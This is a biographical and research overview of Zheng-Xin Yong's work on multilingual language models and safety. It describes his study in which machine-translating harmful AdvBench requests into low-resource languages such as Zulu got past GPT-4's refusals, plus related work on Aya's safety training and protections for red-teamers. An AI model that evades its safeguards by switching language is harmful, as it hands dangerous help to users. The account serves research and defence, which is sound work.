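# Zheng-Xin Yong: career and research on multilingual language models and safety

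## Education, positions and collaborators

Zheng-Xin Yong is a Malaysian computer scientist who studies how large language models behave in languages other than English. These models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Yong began a PhD at Brown University in 2021. In his best-known work, a 2023 study, he, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach found that the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 were much weaker in languages with little training data. The study won a best paper award at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and *New Scientist* covered it under a headline about GPT-4 giving terrorist advice in Zulu. On his homepage, Yong calls it the seminal work on testing models for safety in many languages.

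Yong is the family name. His name appears as "Zheng-Xin Yong" on most of his papers and as "Yong Zheng-Xin" on his website, and the order varies elsewhere too. The catalogue entry for Yong, Watson and colleagues' *Frame Shift Prediction* (2022), a paper from his undergraduate years, lists him as "Yong, Zheng Xin".

Zulu is a low-resource language. Millions of South Africans speak it as a first language, but there is little Zulu text online and even less that is labelled for training. The term "low-resource" refers to the amount of digital text and labelled data, regardless of how many people speak the language. A developer who wants a model to work in Zulu might train a single multilingual model on text in many languages, including Zulu, or use language adaptation, which means taking a model that does not cover Zulu and training it further in Zulu. Both approaches rely partly on cross-lingual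 transfer, which means applying what a model learned in one language to others.

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from later stages of training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on tasks written as instructions so that it follows new ones. Safety training is meant to make it refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. Preference tuning can serve either purpose and trains the model on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. If developers do this training mainly in English, the model may refuse a request in English but still answer it in Zulu. An input that gets past safety training is called a jailbreak. Red-teaming means looking for such failures before others find them.

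The gap persisted after GPT-4. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, wrote that safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a few well-resourced languages. It added that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

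### Chronology

Most of the dates below come from the 31 October 2024 version of Yong's *Curriculum Vitae*. The last row is based on the fellowship's page.

| Dates | Institution | Role | Adviser or supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2017 – May 2021 | Minerva University | BSc, computer science (minor in business) | Patrick Watson |
| June 2019 – Dec 2020 | FrameNet project | Research intern, Google Summer of Code | Tiago Torrent, Oliver Czulo, Collin Baker |
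| July 2021 – | Brown University | PhD student, computer science | Stephen Bach |
| Aug 2021 – Dec 2022 | BigScience | Research collaborator and lead | Vassilina Nikoulina |
| May 2023 – Feb 2024 | Cohere For AI | Research collaborator | Julia Kreutzer, Sara Hooker |
| June 2024 – (ongoing in Oct 2024) | Meta, FAIR | Research scientist intern | Jean Maillard, Michael Auli, Marta Costa-jussà |
| July – Oct 2024 | Meta, GenAI Trust | Research collaborator | Jianfeng Chi |
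| Spring 2026 | Constellation, Berkeley | Astra Fellow | Not public |

This record is largely self-reported and has small inconsistencies. In his website's news entries, Yong writes that he started at Brown in June 2021, a month earlier than the date in his CV, and joined Cohere's safety team in September 2023, four months later than the CV date. The second difference may only mean that he took part in the wider project before joining the team. Neither difference affects the order of events. Outside sources confirm both FrameNet summers, the Brown affiliation and the Astra Fellowship.

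### Minerva and FrameNet

Before university, Yong worked on a lung cancer diagnosis project that made him a finalist in the 2016 Google Science Fair. His first sustained research, at Minerva, was on FrameNet, a database that records word meanings by linking words to "frames".

A frame is a scene together with the participants and props that belong to it. FrameNet Brasil's *GSoC 2020* (2020) uses the verb "tour" as its example. To understand the word, a speaker must have in mind a tourist, an attraction and a place, which are the core elements of the Touring frame. Annotators build the FrameNet database by hand, marking which word in a sentence evokes which frame and which other words fill its roles. This is slow, and most languages have no such database.

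Yong worked on the problem for two summers through Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to contribute to open-source projects. Red Hen Lab's *Google Summer of Code 2019 Projects* (2019) describes his work as annotating NewsScape, a television news archive, with FrameNet labels and expanding FrameNet using BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary network. The expansion work led to a 2020 paper on SDEC-AD, a method that combines semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled examples, with anomaly detection, which flags items that do not fit learned patterns.

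The 2020 project moved to several languages. FrameNet Brasil wanted a system that could project frame labels from an annotated text onto its translations, so that a new FrameNet would not have to start from nothing. But a good translation can change the frame. In "Everybody has an interest in education", the noun "interest" evokes a frame about a feeling directed at a topic. The Brazilian Portuguese translation uses a reflexive verb, *interessar-se*, whose frame is about a topic stirring an emotion in someone, so copying the English label would be wrong.

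Yong and colleagues called this a frame shift and tried to predict it. From an existing set of annotated translations, they extracted 316 English–Portuguese word pairs and 95 English–German pairs, and found shifts in 22.4% of the Portuguese pairs and 36% of the German pairs. Some shifts came from grammar and others from the translator's choice of detail, as when English "said" became "asked" in Portuguese. The two frames in a shift were often several links apart in FrameNet's network, but a path connected them for 102 of 104 pairs, which suggested that the network might help predict shifts.

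Their model, a graph attention network, treats each of FrameNet's 1,224 frames as a node and represents each one numerically as a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours' representations, with the weights learned in training. A final layer combines the English word's frame with representations of both words and their parts of speech, and outputs a probability for every possible frame in the translation. Because they had only 411 examples for a choice among 1,224 frames, the researchers also trained the network on four side tasks for which they had more data. One was to predict whether two frames are linked, and the most useful was to restore frame labels that the researchers had deliberately scrambled.

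The model scored 79.7 out of 100 with the side tasks and 55.9 without them. Copying the English frame scored 74.3. The model's margin over copying is weaker than it looks, because the model got credit if the right frame was among its top five guesses. Copying yields only one guess, and its scores almost exactly match the share of pairs with no shift. The paper's more interesting result is in Portuguese, where the side tasks raised the score from 57.1 to 83.1 although their data contained no Portuguese sentences. This is cross-lingual transfer on a small scale, between closely related European languages. Yong returned to the same question in doctoral work with much larger models.

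### Brown, Bach and Menghini

Stephen Bach, whose background is not in multilingual research, became Yong's adviser in 2021. He works on weakly supervised, zero-shot and few-shot learning, and wants to reduce the human labour that AI requires, according to his biography in Snorkel AI's *Stephen Bach*. Weak supervision replaces hand labelling with cheaper, noisier sources of labels. In zero-shot and few-shot learning, a model does a task after seeing no examples of it or only a few. Bach was a core contributor to Snorkel, a framework for weak supervision, and co-led the team behind T0, an early family of instruction-tuned models.

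Bach and Yong work on different subjects, but Bach's methods for learning from few labels suit Yong's interest in low-resource languages, where labels are scarce and expensive. Bach also brought Yong into BigScience, the open collaboration in which Yong led research on adding languages to the multilingual model BLOOM.

Yong passed his candidacy exam, which clears a doctoral student to go on to the dissertation, in May 2023. A month later he published a reflection on the first two years of his doctorate on his blog, *Yong's Commonplace Book*. He describes weekly one-to-one meetings with Bach in addition to the lab's group meeting, occasional conversations over coffee about research ideas and the state of AI, and feedback on broad direction and technical detail. He was grateful that Bach supported a multilingual agenda without having worked on one. He also got feedback at a fortnightly meeting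 that Bach's students shared with those of two other Brown professors. Yong wrote this account while Bach was still supervising him, so it should probably be read with some caution.

In the same essay, he writes that he spent 16 months on an idea that looked simple and feasible, and gave it up only after he and his collaborators had run out of explanations for why it did not work. He learned from this to run small experiments early to see whether an idea can work at all, and to set up good baselines. He also began to look for questions on which existing theory or evidence conflicts, since a well-designed test of such a question is informative whatever the result. After taking on too much at once, he decided never again to lead two engineering-heavy projects at the same time.

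He liked large open collaborations and credited them with giving him ideas from outside his own area. Some of his papers from Brown have dozens or hundreds of authors, and others have two or three. Cristina Menghini, then a postdoctoral researcher at Brown's Data Science Institute, worked with Yong and Bach on two small-team papers, the GPT-4 study and one introducing LexC-Gen, a method for generating training data in languages that have very little of it.

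### Cohere and Meta

From 2023 Yong also worked with industry laboratories. He volunteered at Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), the research arm of the company Cohere, where he red-teamed Aya, an open multilingual model. In an essay on looking for internships, Yong (2024) lists his other commitments in the autumn of 2023: LexC-Gen, his role as Aya's ambassador for Malay, two Southeast Asian language projects, classes, and a separate project on the National Institutes of Health grant that paid for his PhD.

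Yong searched for an internship from September 2023 to February 2024 and interviewed at ten companies, including Google, Salesforce, Adobe and Alibaba's DAMO research institute. Most took two to three months from application to decision. He was unsure at first whether the search was worth his time. AI development was centred on English and becoming more closed, and he feared spending a summer on work that was unrelated to his research or that he could not publish. He could have stayed at Brown and continued his own research. He received several offers and chose FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group.

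At FAIR, Yong worked on toxicity and bias in Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech models. Alongside the internship, he joined Meta's GenAI Trust team for a study, published in 2025, of how fine-tuning can undo a multilingual model's safety training. In the August 2024 version of his *Curriculum Vitae*, he names only Maillard as his supervisor at FAIR and lists the GenAI Trust work under the same internship, with Chi as "point-of-contact". By October, he had added Auli and Costa-jussà as FAIR supervisors, given the GenAI Trust project its own dates and called Chi his supervisor. The table follows the later version because it is fuller and was written near the end of the work.

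### The Astra Fellowship and after

In 2026 Yong moved closer to work on catastrophic AI risk by joining Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a funded, in-person programme at its research centre in Berkeley for people who want to work full-time on AI safety or start their own projects in it. The 2026 round began on 5 January and ran to the end of March, with an extension to the end of June. Fellows receive $8,400 a month, and those doing empirical research get about $15,000 a month more for computing. Constellation lists Yong in the spring 2026 cohort with a short testimonial, in which he values the "direct access to experienced researchers", but does not name his mentor or project.

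Yong's last dated position on record is the spring 2026 Astra fellowship. A web search in December 2026 found neither a completed thesis nor a later position, but that is thin evidence, and he may well have finished the degree or taken a job since. A copy of his homepage stored in June 2026 doesn't mention Astra and still describes him as a fourth-year student looking for a research job in industry. Someone who started in mid-2021 would have finished a fourth year in mid-2025, so the text was probably about a year old by then. The November 2025 proceedings containing Yong, Ermis and colleagues' *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) still list him at Brown.

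## Building models and data for more languages

In his first years at Brown, Yong worked mainly on getting language models to handle more languages. Most of this research dates from 2021 to 2024, and its models are now several generations old. The work concerns how much text a model needs to learn a language and what researchers can do for languages that don't have enough.

### BigScience and BLOOM

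BigScience set out to build and publicly release a large language model. It began with a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly to something the project released (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). The main product was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), trained on text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

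The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing. This put people who knew a language in charge of its data, but it made coverage depend on who had joined, and BLOOM left out Russian and Korean. The amount of text also varied widely, and some languages that BLOOM officially covered had very little. The training data included 485 gigabytes of English and 8.5 megabytes of Zulu, a ratio of about 57,000 to one.

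Yong appears on four of BLOOM's contributor lists (prompt engineering, architecture, evaluation and broader impacts) but not among its "major contributors". His individual contributions are easier to identify in the projects that grew out of BLOOM.

One was PromptSource (Bach, Sanh, Yong and colleagues, 2022), a tool for turning existing datasets into written instructions. A volunteer writes a template with gaps, such as a question about whether one sentence is true if another is, and the tool fills the gaps from each example in a dataset. By early 2022 volunteers had written about 2,000 prompts for roughly 170 datasets. The same working group produced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many prompted tasks. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) report that T0 often outperformed models many times its size on kinds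 of task it had not been trained on. Yong was one of dozens of people in the group, which required three accepted prompted datasets for co-authorship.

He had a larger part in BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists him among the six people who started the project, the nine who supplied prompts or datasets, and the two who converted checkpoints (saved copies of a model). Niklas Muennighoff built the multilingual training set, ran the evaluations and wrote most of the paper.

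The team found that instruction tuning in English alone improved BLOOM's results on sentence completion in many languages by more than 50%. Yong had seen the same kind of cross-lingual transfer in his FrameNet work, with a far smaller model. But BLOOMZ did best when the instructions were in English. On one reasoning test in several languages, where guessing would score 33%, it scored about 53% with English prompts and about 40% with prompts that people had translated into the language of the test.

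### BLOOM+1: adding a language after training

In *BLOOM+1* (2022), the main paper from BigScience's language adaptation research, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues asked whether researchers could add a language to BLOOM cheaply, since retraining it each time would be too expensive. Yong and Vassilina Nikoulina came up with the project. Yong set up the training and evaluation, coordinated the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

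The team added German, Russian, Bulgarian, Thai, Turkish, Greek, Korean and Guarani to BLOOM. Only Guarani, an indigenous South American language, is truly low-resource, and the team had 30,000 sentences of it. For the other seven, the researchers simulated scarcity by using only 100,000 samples of web text per language. They worked with versions of BLOOM from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters because adapting the full model would have taken too much computing power.

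They compared three methods. Continued pretraining trains BLOOM further on its original task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), using text in the new language, and can change every parameter. MAD-X freezes the original parameters and inserts small trainable layers, called adapters, into each block of the network. Each adapter compresses the signal passing through it and expands it again. (IA)³ trains even fewer parameters, because it only learns how much to strengthen or weaken signals already in the network. With both MAD-X and (IA)³, the team also used an adapter at the layer where text enters the model.

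They then tested the models without giving them any worked examples. One test was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy on this test, in percent, for the two smallest models before and after adaptation with MAD-X.

| Language | 560M, before | 560M, after | 1.1B, before | 1.1B, after |
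|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.8 | 36.8 | 39.6 | 42.5 |
| Russian | 34.1 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| Turkish | 33.8 | 36.0 | 33.4 | 37.6 |

All six scores rose but stayed close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers ran each adaptation only once and found that different training settings moved scores by one or two points, so the smallest gains may be noise. Results generally improved with model size, but mT0, a rival model whose original training included all the new languages except Guarani, performed best at larger sizes.

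The best method depended on model size. For the smallest model it was continued pretraining, as earlier studies had found. Above three billion parameters, adapters did better, although they train far fewer parameters. They did so even though models with continued pretraining were better at predicting Russian text. To find out why, the researchers tested how close a model's internal representation of a Russian sentence was to that of its English translation. With adapters, the match improved as models grew, but with continued pretraining it was best in the smallest model and much worse in larger ones. The researchers hypothesize that a large model has room to store Russian separately from English, and so makes less use of what it learned in English. Continued pretraining also made models of every size worse at English.

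The amount of data mattered more than any feature of the language. The team adapted a three-billion-parameter model to Russian and Turkish with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, and performance improved with more data. On some tasks, a model adapted with fewer than 100,000 samples did worse than an unadapted one. The researchers estimated from this that effective adaptation takes around 100 million tokens. Word order, language family and an unfamiliar writing system made little difference. An earlier study by Yong and Nikoulina, on a model that covered 13 languages, had suggested the opposite.

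Guarani fits the newer finding. It uses the Latin alphabet, which was common in BLOOM's training data, but the team had only about a million tokens of Guarani text, and adaptation helped only in models above three billion parameters. However, Guarani is a single case, and its text came from a different source than the other languages' text. There is also direct evidence on data size for only two languages. The result is good reason to doubt that script is a major obstacle, but the 100 million figure is best read as a rough guide.

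Adding a language to BLOOMZ was harder. When the researchers trained adapters for its smallest version on ordinary German text, its median accuracy on the German inference test fell from about 38.5% to 33%, the level of guessing. It had apparently lost the ability to follow instructions. They had more success when they started again from the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM and included Russian tasks in the full multilingual instruction mix, which raised the best-prompt scores on two Russian tests. Training on the Russian tasks alone barely helped. They recommended including new languages in instruction tuning, but this requires labelled tasks, which low-resource languages seldom have.

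The final version of *BLOOM+1* (2023) was published at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The team had to build its own adapters for BLOOM. On its *multilingual-modeling* code page, BigScience now directs users to a standard library instead and notes that the original code is no longer maintained.

### LexC-Gen: training data from a dictionary

Languages like Guarani may never have 100 million tokens of digital text, but many have a bilingual dictionary, which is often the first thing linguists produce when they document a language. In *LexC-Gen*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2024) used these dictionaries to make training data for classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories.

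Earlier researchers had taken labelled English texts and replaced each word with its dictionary translation. The trouble is that the dictionaries are small and many of the words in the English texts are not in them. LexC-Gen reverses the order. It starts with words that are in the dictionary and has a language model write English texts around them. The researchers first gave BLOOMZ some practice, using a few hundred labelled English texts. They picked random words from each text and trained the model to write the text from those words and the label. The method then works as follows:

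1. Choose a label at random, such as "positive", and a random set of English words from the dictionary.
2. Have the model write an English text that fits the label and uses as many of the words as possible.
3. Run a separate English classifier on the text, and discard the text if the classifier disagrees with the label.
4. Replace each English word with its translation. If there are several, pick one at random. If there is none, keep the English word.
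5. Train a small classifier for the new language on the resulting texts.

One of the published samples is in Acehnese, a language of northern Sumatra. Suppose the label is "positive" and the words include "bright", "comfortable", "sharp" and "smart". The model writes a glowing review containing "bright and comfortable" and "sharp and smart", and the English classifier also labels it positive. The dictionary turns the first phrase into *trang ngeun mangat* and the second into *tajam ngeun carong*, where *ngeun* means "and". The review's opening word, "Wonderful", stays in English. The text then goes into the training set as a positive example in Acehnese.

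The texts can be strange. In one negative sample, the model called hiking a "wonderful plural pursuit but not for me", presumably because "plural" was on its word list. Such oddities matter little if the classifier only has to learn which words go with which label.

Yong, Menghini and Bach tested the method on 17 languages. For seven Indonesian languages, the task was to classify texts as positive, negative or neutral. For the other ten, including Bambara, Guarani and Twi, the task was to classify texts by topic. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

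| Method | Sentiment (7 languages) | Topic (10 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking BLOOMZ directly | 47.0 | 39.4 |
| Classifier trained on English only | 55.8 | 41.2 |
| Earlier dictionary method | 64.4 | 50.6 |
| LexC-Gen | 70.0 | 59.5 |
| Classifier trained on human translations | 71.0 | 61.6 |
| Asking GPT-4o directly | 73.8 | 62.8 |

LexC-Gen beat the earlier dictionary method by 5.6 points on sentiment and 8.9 on topics, and came close to human translation. For sentiment, this took about 37,000 generated texts, compared with 500 human translations. One graphics processor could generate 100,000 texts in under a day. The filter in step 3 removed about two-thirds of the sentiment texts and raised accuracy from 56.2% to 70.0%.

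The 8.9-point gain probably overstates how much the method would help a typical language. For the topic test, the researchers chose the ten languages in which the earlier dictionary method fell furthest behind human translation, so there was unusual room to improve. The gain is also an average, and results varied widely by language. LexC-Gen beat human translation by 8.5 points in Fijian but trailed it by more than 12 in Tsonga and Tumbuka, two languages of southern Africa.

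OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored higher on both tasks without special training. (The paper gives GPT-4o's topic average as 67.7, but the model's scores for the ten languages average 62.8.) Yong and colleagues note that GPT-4o's training data may have included the test data, which would inflate its results. Even if it did not, LexC-Gen still produces a small classifier that anyone can run and data that researchers can share freely.

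Because LexC-Gen translates word by word, its texts keep English word order, even for languages that put the verb or the object first. An English word like "light" may have one translation for brightness and another for low weight, and LexC-Gen chooses between them without considering the context. About a third of the English words in the generated texts were not in the dictionary. A classifier can often still recognise a complaint or a sports report from its vocabulary. Translation and finding names in a text depend much more on grammar, and reasoning depends on the meaning of whole sentences. The researchers did not test LexC-Gen on these tasks, and they say that its output is no substitute for text written by speakers.

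### Southeast Asian languages

Around 2023, Yong formed a research group on language technology for Southeast Asia, according to his speaker biography on Underline, a site for conference talks. One of its subjects was code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. A speaker in Kuala Lumpur might start a sentence in Malay and finish it in English. People do this mostly in speech and informal messages, so researchers have little of it to train models on.

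In *Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts*, Yong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could write the missing code-mixed data. They covered languages used in Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam. For example, they prompted models for a sentence about artificial intelligence that mixed English and Tamil. They also asked for Singlish, an English-based creole widely spoken in Singapore. BLOOMZ and Google's Flan-T5-XXL failed most of the time, and otherwise only inserted loanwords or nouns related to the topic. ChatGPT did better, but its success varied widely with the wording of the prompt and the pair of languages. So a model that had learned several languages separately could not necessarily mix them as bilingual people do. *WIRED* covered the study, according to Yong's publications page.

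In a 2023 paper, A. Seza Doğruöz, Sunayana Sitaram and Yong reviewed 68 datasets of mixed-language text and speech. They found that most paired English with another language, although people mix many other pairs. They also found that the collectors had paid too little attention to where speakers lived, their social background and the setting of the conversation.

SEACrowd, a 2024 project by Holy Lovenia and 60 co-authors, including Yong, addressed the wider shortage of data. Southeast Asia has more than 1,300 indigenous languages. The team gathered text, image and audio datasets in nearly 1,000 of the region's languages and put them into a standard format. They could test models on only 36 indigenous languages, which suggests that few have enough good data for evaluation.

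Yong also co-authored Sailor2 (2025), a family of open models for 13 Southeast Asian languages, with 40 others. Its developers continued pretraining Qwen2.5 on 400 billion tokens of text from the region and 100 billion "replay" tokens, and the model kept its Chinese and English. In BLOOM+1, which used a tiny fraction of this data, continued pretraining had performed worse than adapters and damaged the model's English. The largest Sailor2 model matched GPT-4o in comparisons across the region's languages. This suggests that an open model can catch up in a language if developers can find billions of tokens of text, but few of SEACrowd's 1,000 languages are likely to have that much.

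Language coverage was still uneven in mid-2025. Hult (2025) reported in *The world's best AI models operate in English* that even a major language like Cantonese risked falling further behind. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 findings suggest a similar imbalance in safety training.

### Speech recognition for unfamiliar accents

During his internship at Meta, Yong moved from working on text to working on speech. With Vineel Pratap, Michael Auli and one other co-author, he studied how to collect training recordings so that a speech recognition system can handle accents missing from those recordings. They published the results in 2025 at Interspeech, a speech technology conference. Their experiments separated the effects of the number of speakers, the amount of audio from each speaker and the variety of accents, which usually change together.

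For a fixed number of hours, recording more people for less time each worked better. With 100 hours, for example, this would favour 100 people speaking for an hour each over ten people speaking for ten. The system also gained more from additional hours when there were more speakers. The researchers were surprised that deliberately choosing people with different accents added very little once the number of speakers was the same. They advised teams building a system for a new language to prioritise the number of speakers. This suits low-resource languages because counting speakers is much easier than mapping a language's accents.

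## Testing safeguards across languages and reviewing the field

The data shortage that Yong tried to overcome in BLOOM+1 and LexC-Gen also affects safety, because a model that learned to refuse harmful requests mainly in English may still answer them in Zulu. Yong tested this in 2023.

### The GPT-4 study

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, measured how often GPT-4 went along with harmful requests in different languages. They machine-translated AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 such requests in English, into 12 languages, four each in a low-, mid- and high-resource group. They then labeled GPT-4's answers by hand as "bypass" if they engaged with the request, "reject" if they refused, and "unclear" if they were nonsense or missed the point. The table gives the percentage of requests that ended in a bypass.

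| Group | Any of the four languages | Each language alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 79.0 | Zulu 53.1, Scots Gaelic 43.1, Hmong 28.9, Guarani 16.0 |
| Mid-resource | 21.9 | Bengali 13.3, Thai 10.4, Hebrew 7.1, Ukrainian 2.3 |
| High-resource | 11.0 | Hindi 6.5, Arabic 3.7, Mandarin 2.7, Italian 0.6 |
| English | – | 1.0 |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that got through in at least one of the four low-resource languages. No single language came close to that rate. The researchers counted this way because a determined attacker could try several languages. The 1% rate for English is based on one attempt per request rather than four, so the combined rate for the high-resource group, 11%, is a fairer comparison. The low-resource rate is still about seven times as high.

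Guarani and Hmong had lower bypass rates than Zulu mainly because GPT-4 handled them badly. About two-thirds of its answers in each language were unclear, and it refused only 5% of the requests in Hmong. Even the successful answers were less detailed than those from a well-known English jailbreak. The bypass rate is therefore a good measure of how often the safeguard failed but a weaker measure of how useful the answers were.

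Before this, people had mostly seen poor coverage of a language as a problem for its speakers, who got worse tools. Yong and colleagues argued that it had become a risk to every user. About 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages and could be using chatbots with weak safeguards. People who speak none of these languages could exploit the same weakness through public translation tools. The argument applies only if the model is competent enough in a language to do harm in it. GPT-4 was that competent in Zulu, but much less so in Guarani.

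The researchers told OpenAI about the problem before they published. They described it in full because it was simple enough for others to find.

The study tested only the version of GPT-4 released in June 2023, so its figures do not describe later versions or other models. The researchers suspected that safety training had failed to generalise to languages the model already knew, but they did not test this. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and the researchers write that they show how the safeguard fails, not why. They also relied on machine translation and did not check how many of the unclear answers came from bad translations.

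The study won the best paper award at SoLaR, a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling, whose organisers chose it from 121 submissions, according to Brown CS's *Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini, And Stephen Bach Earn A Socially Responsible Language*. Other groups reached similar results at about the same time. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found four widely used models less safe outside English. Deng and colleagues found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw out harmful content, even when the user meant no harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still cites both Deng's result and Yong's 79% as standard evidence of the gap.

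### The role of pretraining

One possible cause is that developers had too few safety examples in low-resource languages. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Johns Hopkins University, tested this on Llama 2, which Meta had released both with and without safety training. Without safety training, the model's rate of harmful answers, leaving out irrelevant ones, was 77% in high-resource languages and 80% in low-resource ones. With Meta's safety training, the rates were 36% and 57%, so most of the gap arose during that training.

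The researchers then did their own safety training, with the same examples translated into every language. The gap appeared again, at 57% and 71%, so uneven safety data cannot be the whole cause. They cautiously suggest that Llama 2's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, included too little text in the low-resource languages for the model to benefit from safety examples in them.

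Their most direct test of this idea is weak. When they repeated the safety training on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap did not narrow. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also complicates the idea, because it reports that harmfulness was still detectable inside models in languages where the models failed to refuse.

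### Making Aya safer

Yong's group was able to try a remedy with Aya, a model that follows instructions in 101 languages, about half of them low-resource. Yong is third of the 17 authors listed on *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), and the safety tests use his translated version of AdvBench and his definition of harm. An answer counted as harmful if it was on topic and offered something usable towards the malicious goal. Fluent speakers rated the answers to 120 requests each in English, Arabic and Hindi. GPT-4 rated answers in those languages and eight more, and its ratings matched the human ones 93% of the time.

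Before any safety work, Aya gave harmful answers to 89–90% of the requests in each of the three languages rated by humans. By GPT-4's ratings, the figure for Zulu was only 65%, because Aya was less able to write correct, usable answers in Zulu. Aya had no safeguards in any language and, like Llama 2 before safety training, was no more dangerous in low-resource languages than in English.

The team first added a standing instruction, in the user's language, to check each request for harm and decline if necessary. Aya then refused 88% of harmful requests on average. But such instructions can make a model refuse harmless requests, and in one test the added instruction made Aya more likely to produce toxic text about racial and gender groups.

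The team next used safety context distillation. They gave an early version of Aya harmful requests along with the instruction and collected its refusals. They then trained the final model on these pairs, leaving out the instruction so that the model would learn to refuse without it. These examples made up 3% of the training mix.

This cut harmful answers to between 4% and 11% by human rating, with the highest rate in Hindi. The safer model scored slightly lower on general benchmarks, losing between 0.2 and 3.2 points. On ordinary requests, people preferred the original model's answer 36% of the time and the safer model's 28% of the time, and called the rest a tie. They also found the refusals repetitive and too apologetic.

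The reduction is large but probably a best case. The test requests came from one of the collections that supplied the training requests, and the team did not test skilled jailbreaking. They also measured harm in only 11 of Aya's 101 languages. For most of the others, they had training examples from a translation system whose quality they doubted.

### Surveying the field

Yong and colleagues at Brown and Cohere Labs next surveyed which languages safety researchers study, and published the results in 2025 at EMNLP, a major language processing conference. They collected nearly 300 papers from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) that had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They manually removed the 28% that were not about the safety of language models, and recorded the topic and languages of the rest. To check consistency, pairs of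 annotators labelled the same samples of 20 papers, and their average agreement was between 0.80 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

| Year | English only | Other languages | Share covering other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

The gap the researchers describe widened from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, as the field grew very quickly. But the share of papers covering other languages, calculated here from the researchers' counts, was about the same in 2023 and 2024, and slightly higher in those years than in the first three years combined.

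Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Smaller languages mostly appeared in large multilingual comparisons, which cover each language only briefly. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did.

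The survey also looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but developers reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only five.

Yong and colleagues recommend that conferences publish the language information that authors already submit with their papers, and that organisers set up special tracks and shared tasks on multilingual safety. They also want researchers to report a model's score in its worst language as well as its average. Using scores from *All Languages Matter*, they show that ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its lowest score was below PaLM 2's lowest. ChatGPT's worst language was Bengali, where it scored 62.6 and PaLM 2 scored 78.1, so the averages would have misled anyone choosing between the two for Bengali speakers.

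In the survey, the researchers also recommend testing models on language as people actually use it, including the code-mixed sentences that Yong had studied in Southeast Asia. They call for training data that reflects local ideas of harm. In Southeast Asia, for example, "banana" can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who seems to have adopted Western values, and developers who only translate English safety data are unlikely to cover it. The researchers suggest working with linguists and anthropologists to write principles for particular cultures, having a model revise its own answers to fit them, and asking native speakers to check the results.

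The sample has clear limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It leaves out machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, so it would have missed Yong's own GPT-4 study. The two keywords are also a rough filter. A paper on hate speech in Hindi might never use the word "safety", so the survey may undercount work on languages other than English. The counts stop in 2024, and the field was growing several-fold a year.

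### Legal protection for outside testers

If few companies report safety work in other languages, much of the testing falls to outsiders. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Yong wrote with 22 others, proposed protections for them. The leading companies' terms of service forbade most tests of this kind, and a researcher who looked for flaws could lose an account or face a lawsuit. The group knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and listed the flaw found in the GPT-4 study among those that outside researchers had uncovered.

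They asked companies for two voluntary commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows set rules for reporting flaws. The second was a technical safe harbour, a promise to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and to restore any they suspended by mistake.

Longpre and colleagues raise the main objection to their own proposal, which is that a company cannot easily tell an honest tester from a malicious user who claims to be one. They answer that the legal promise would cover only people who had kept to the rules, and that a court could judge their conduct afterwards. To decide whose accounts to protect, they suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company that did not want to share control could instead offer an independent appeal.

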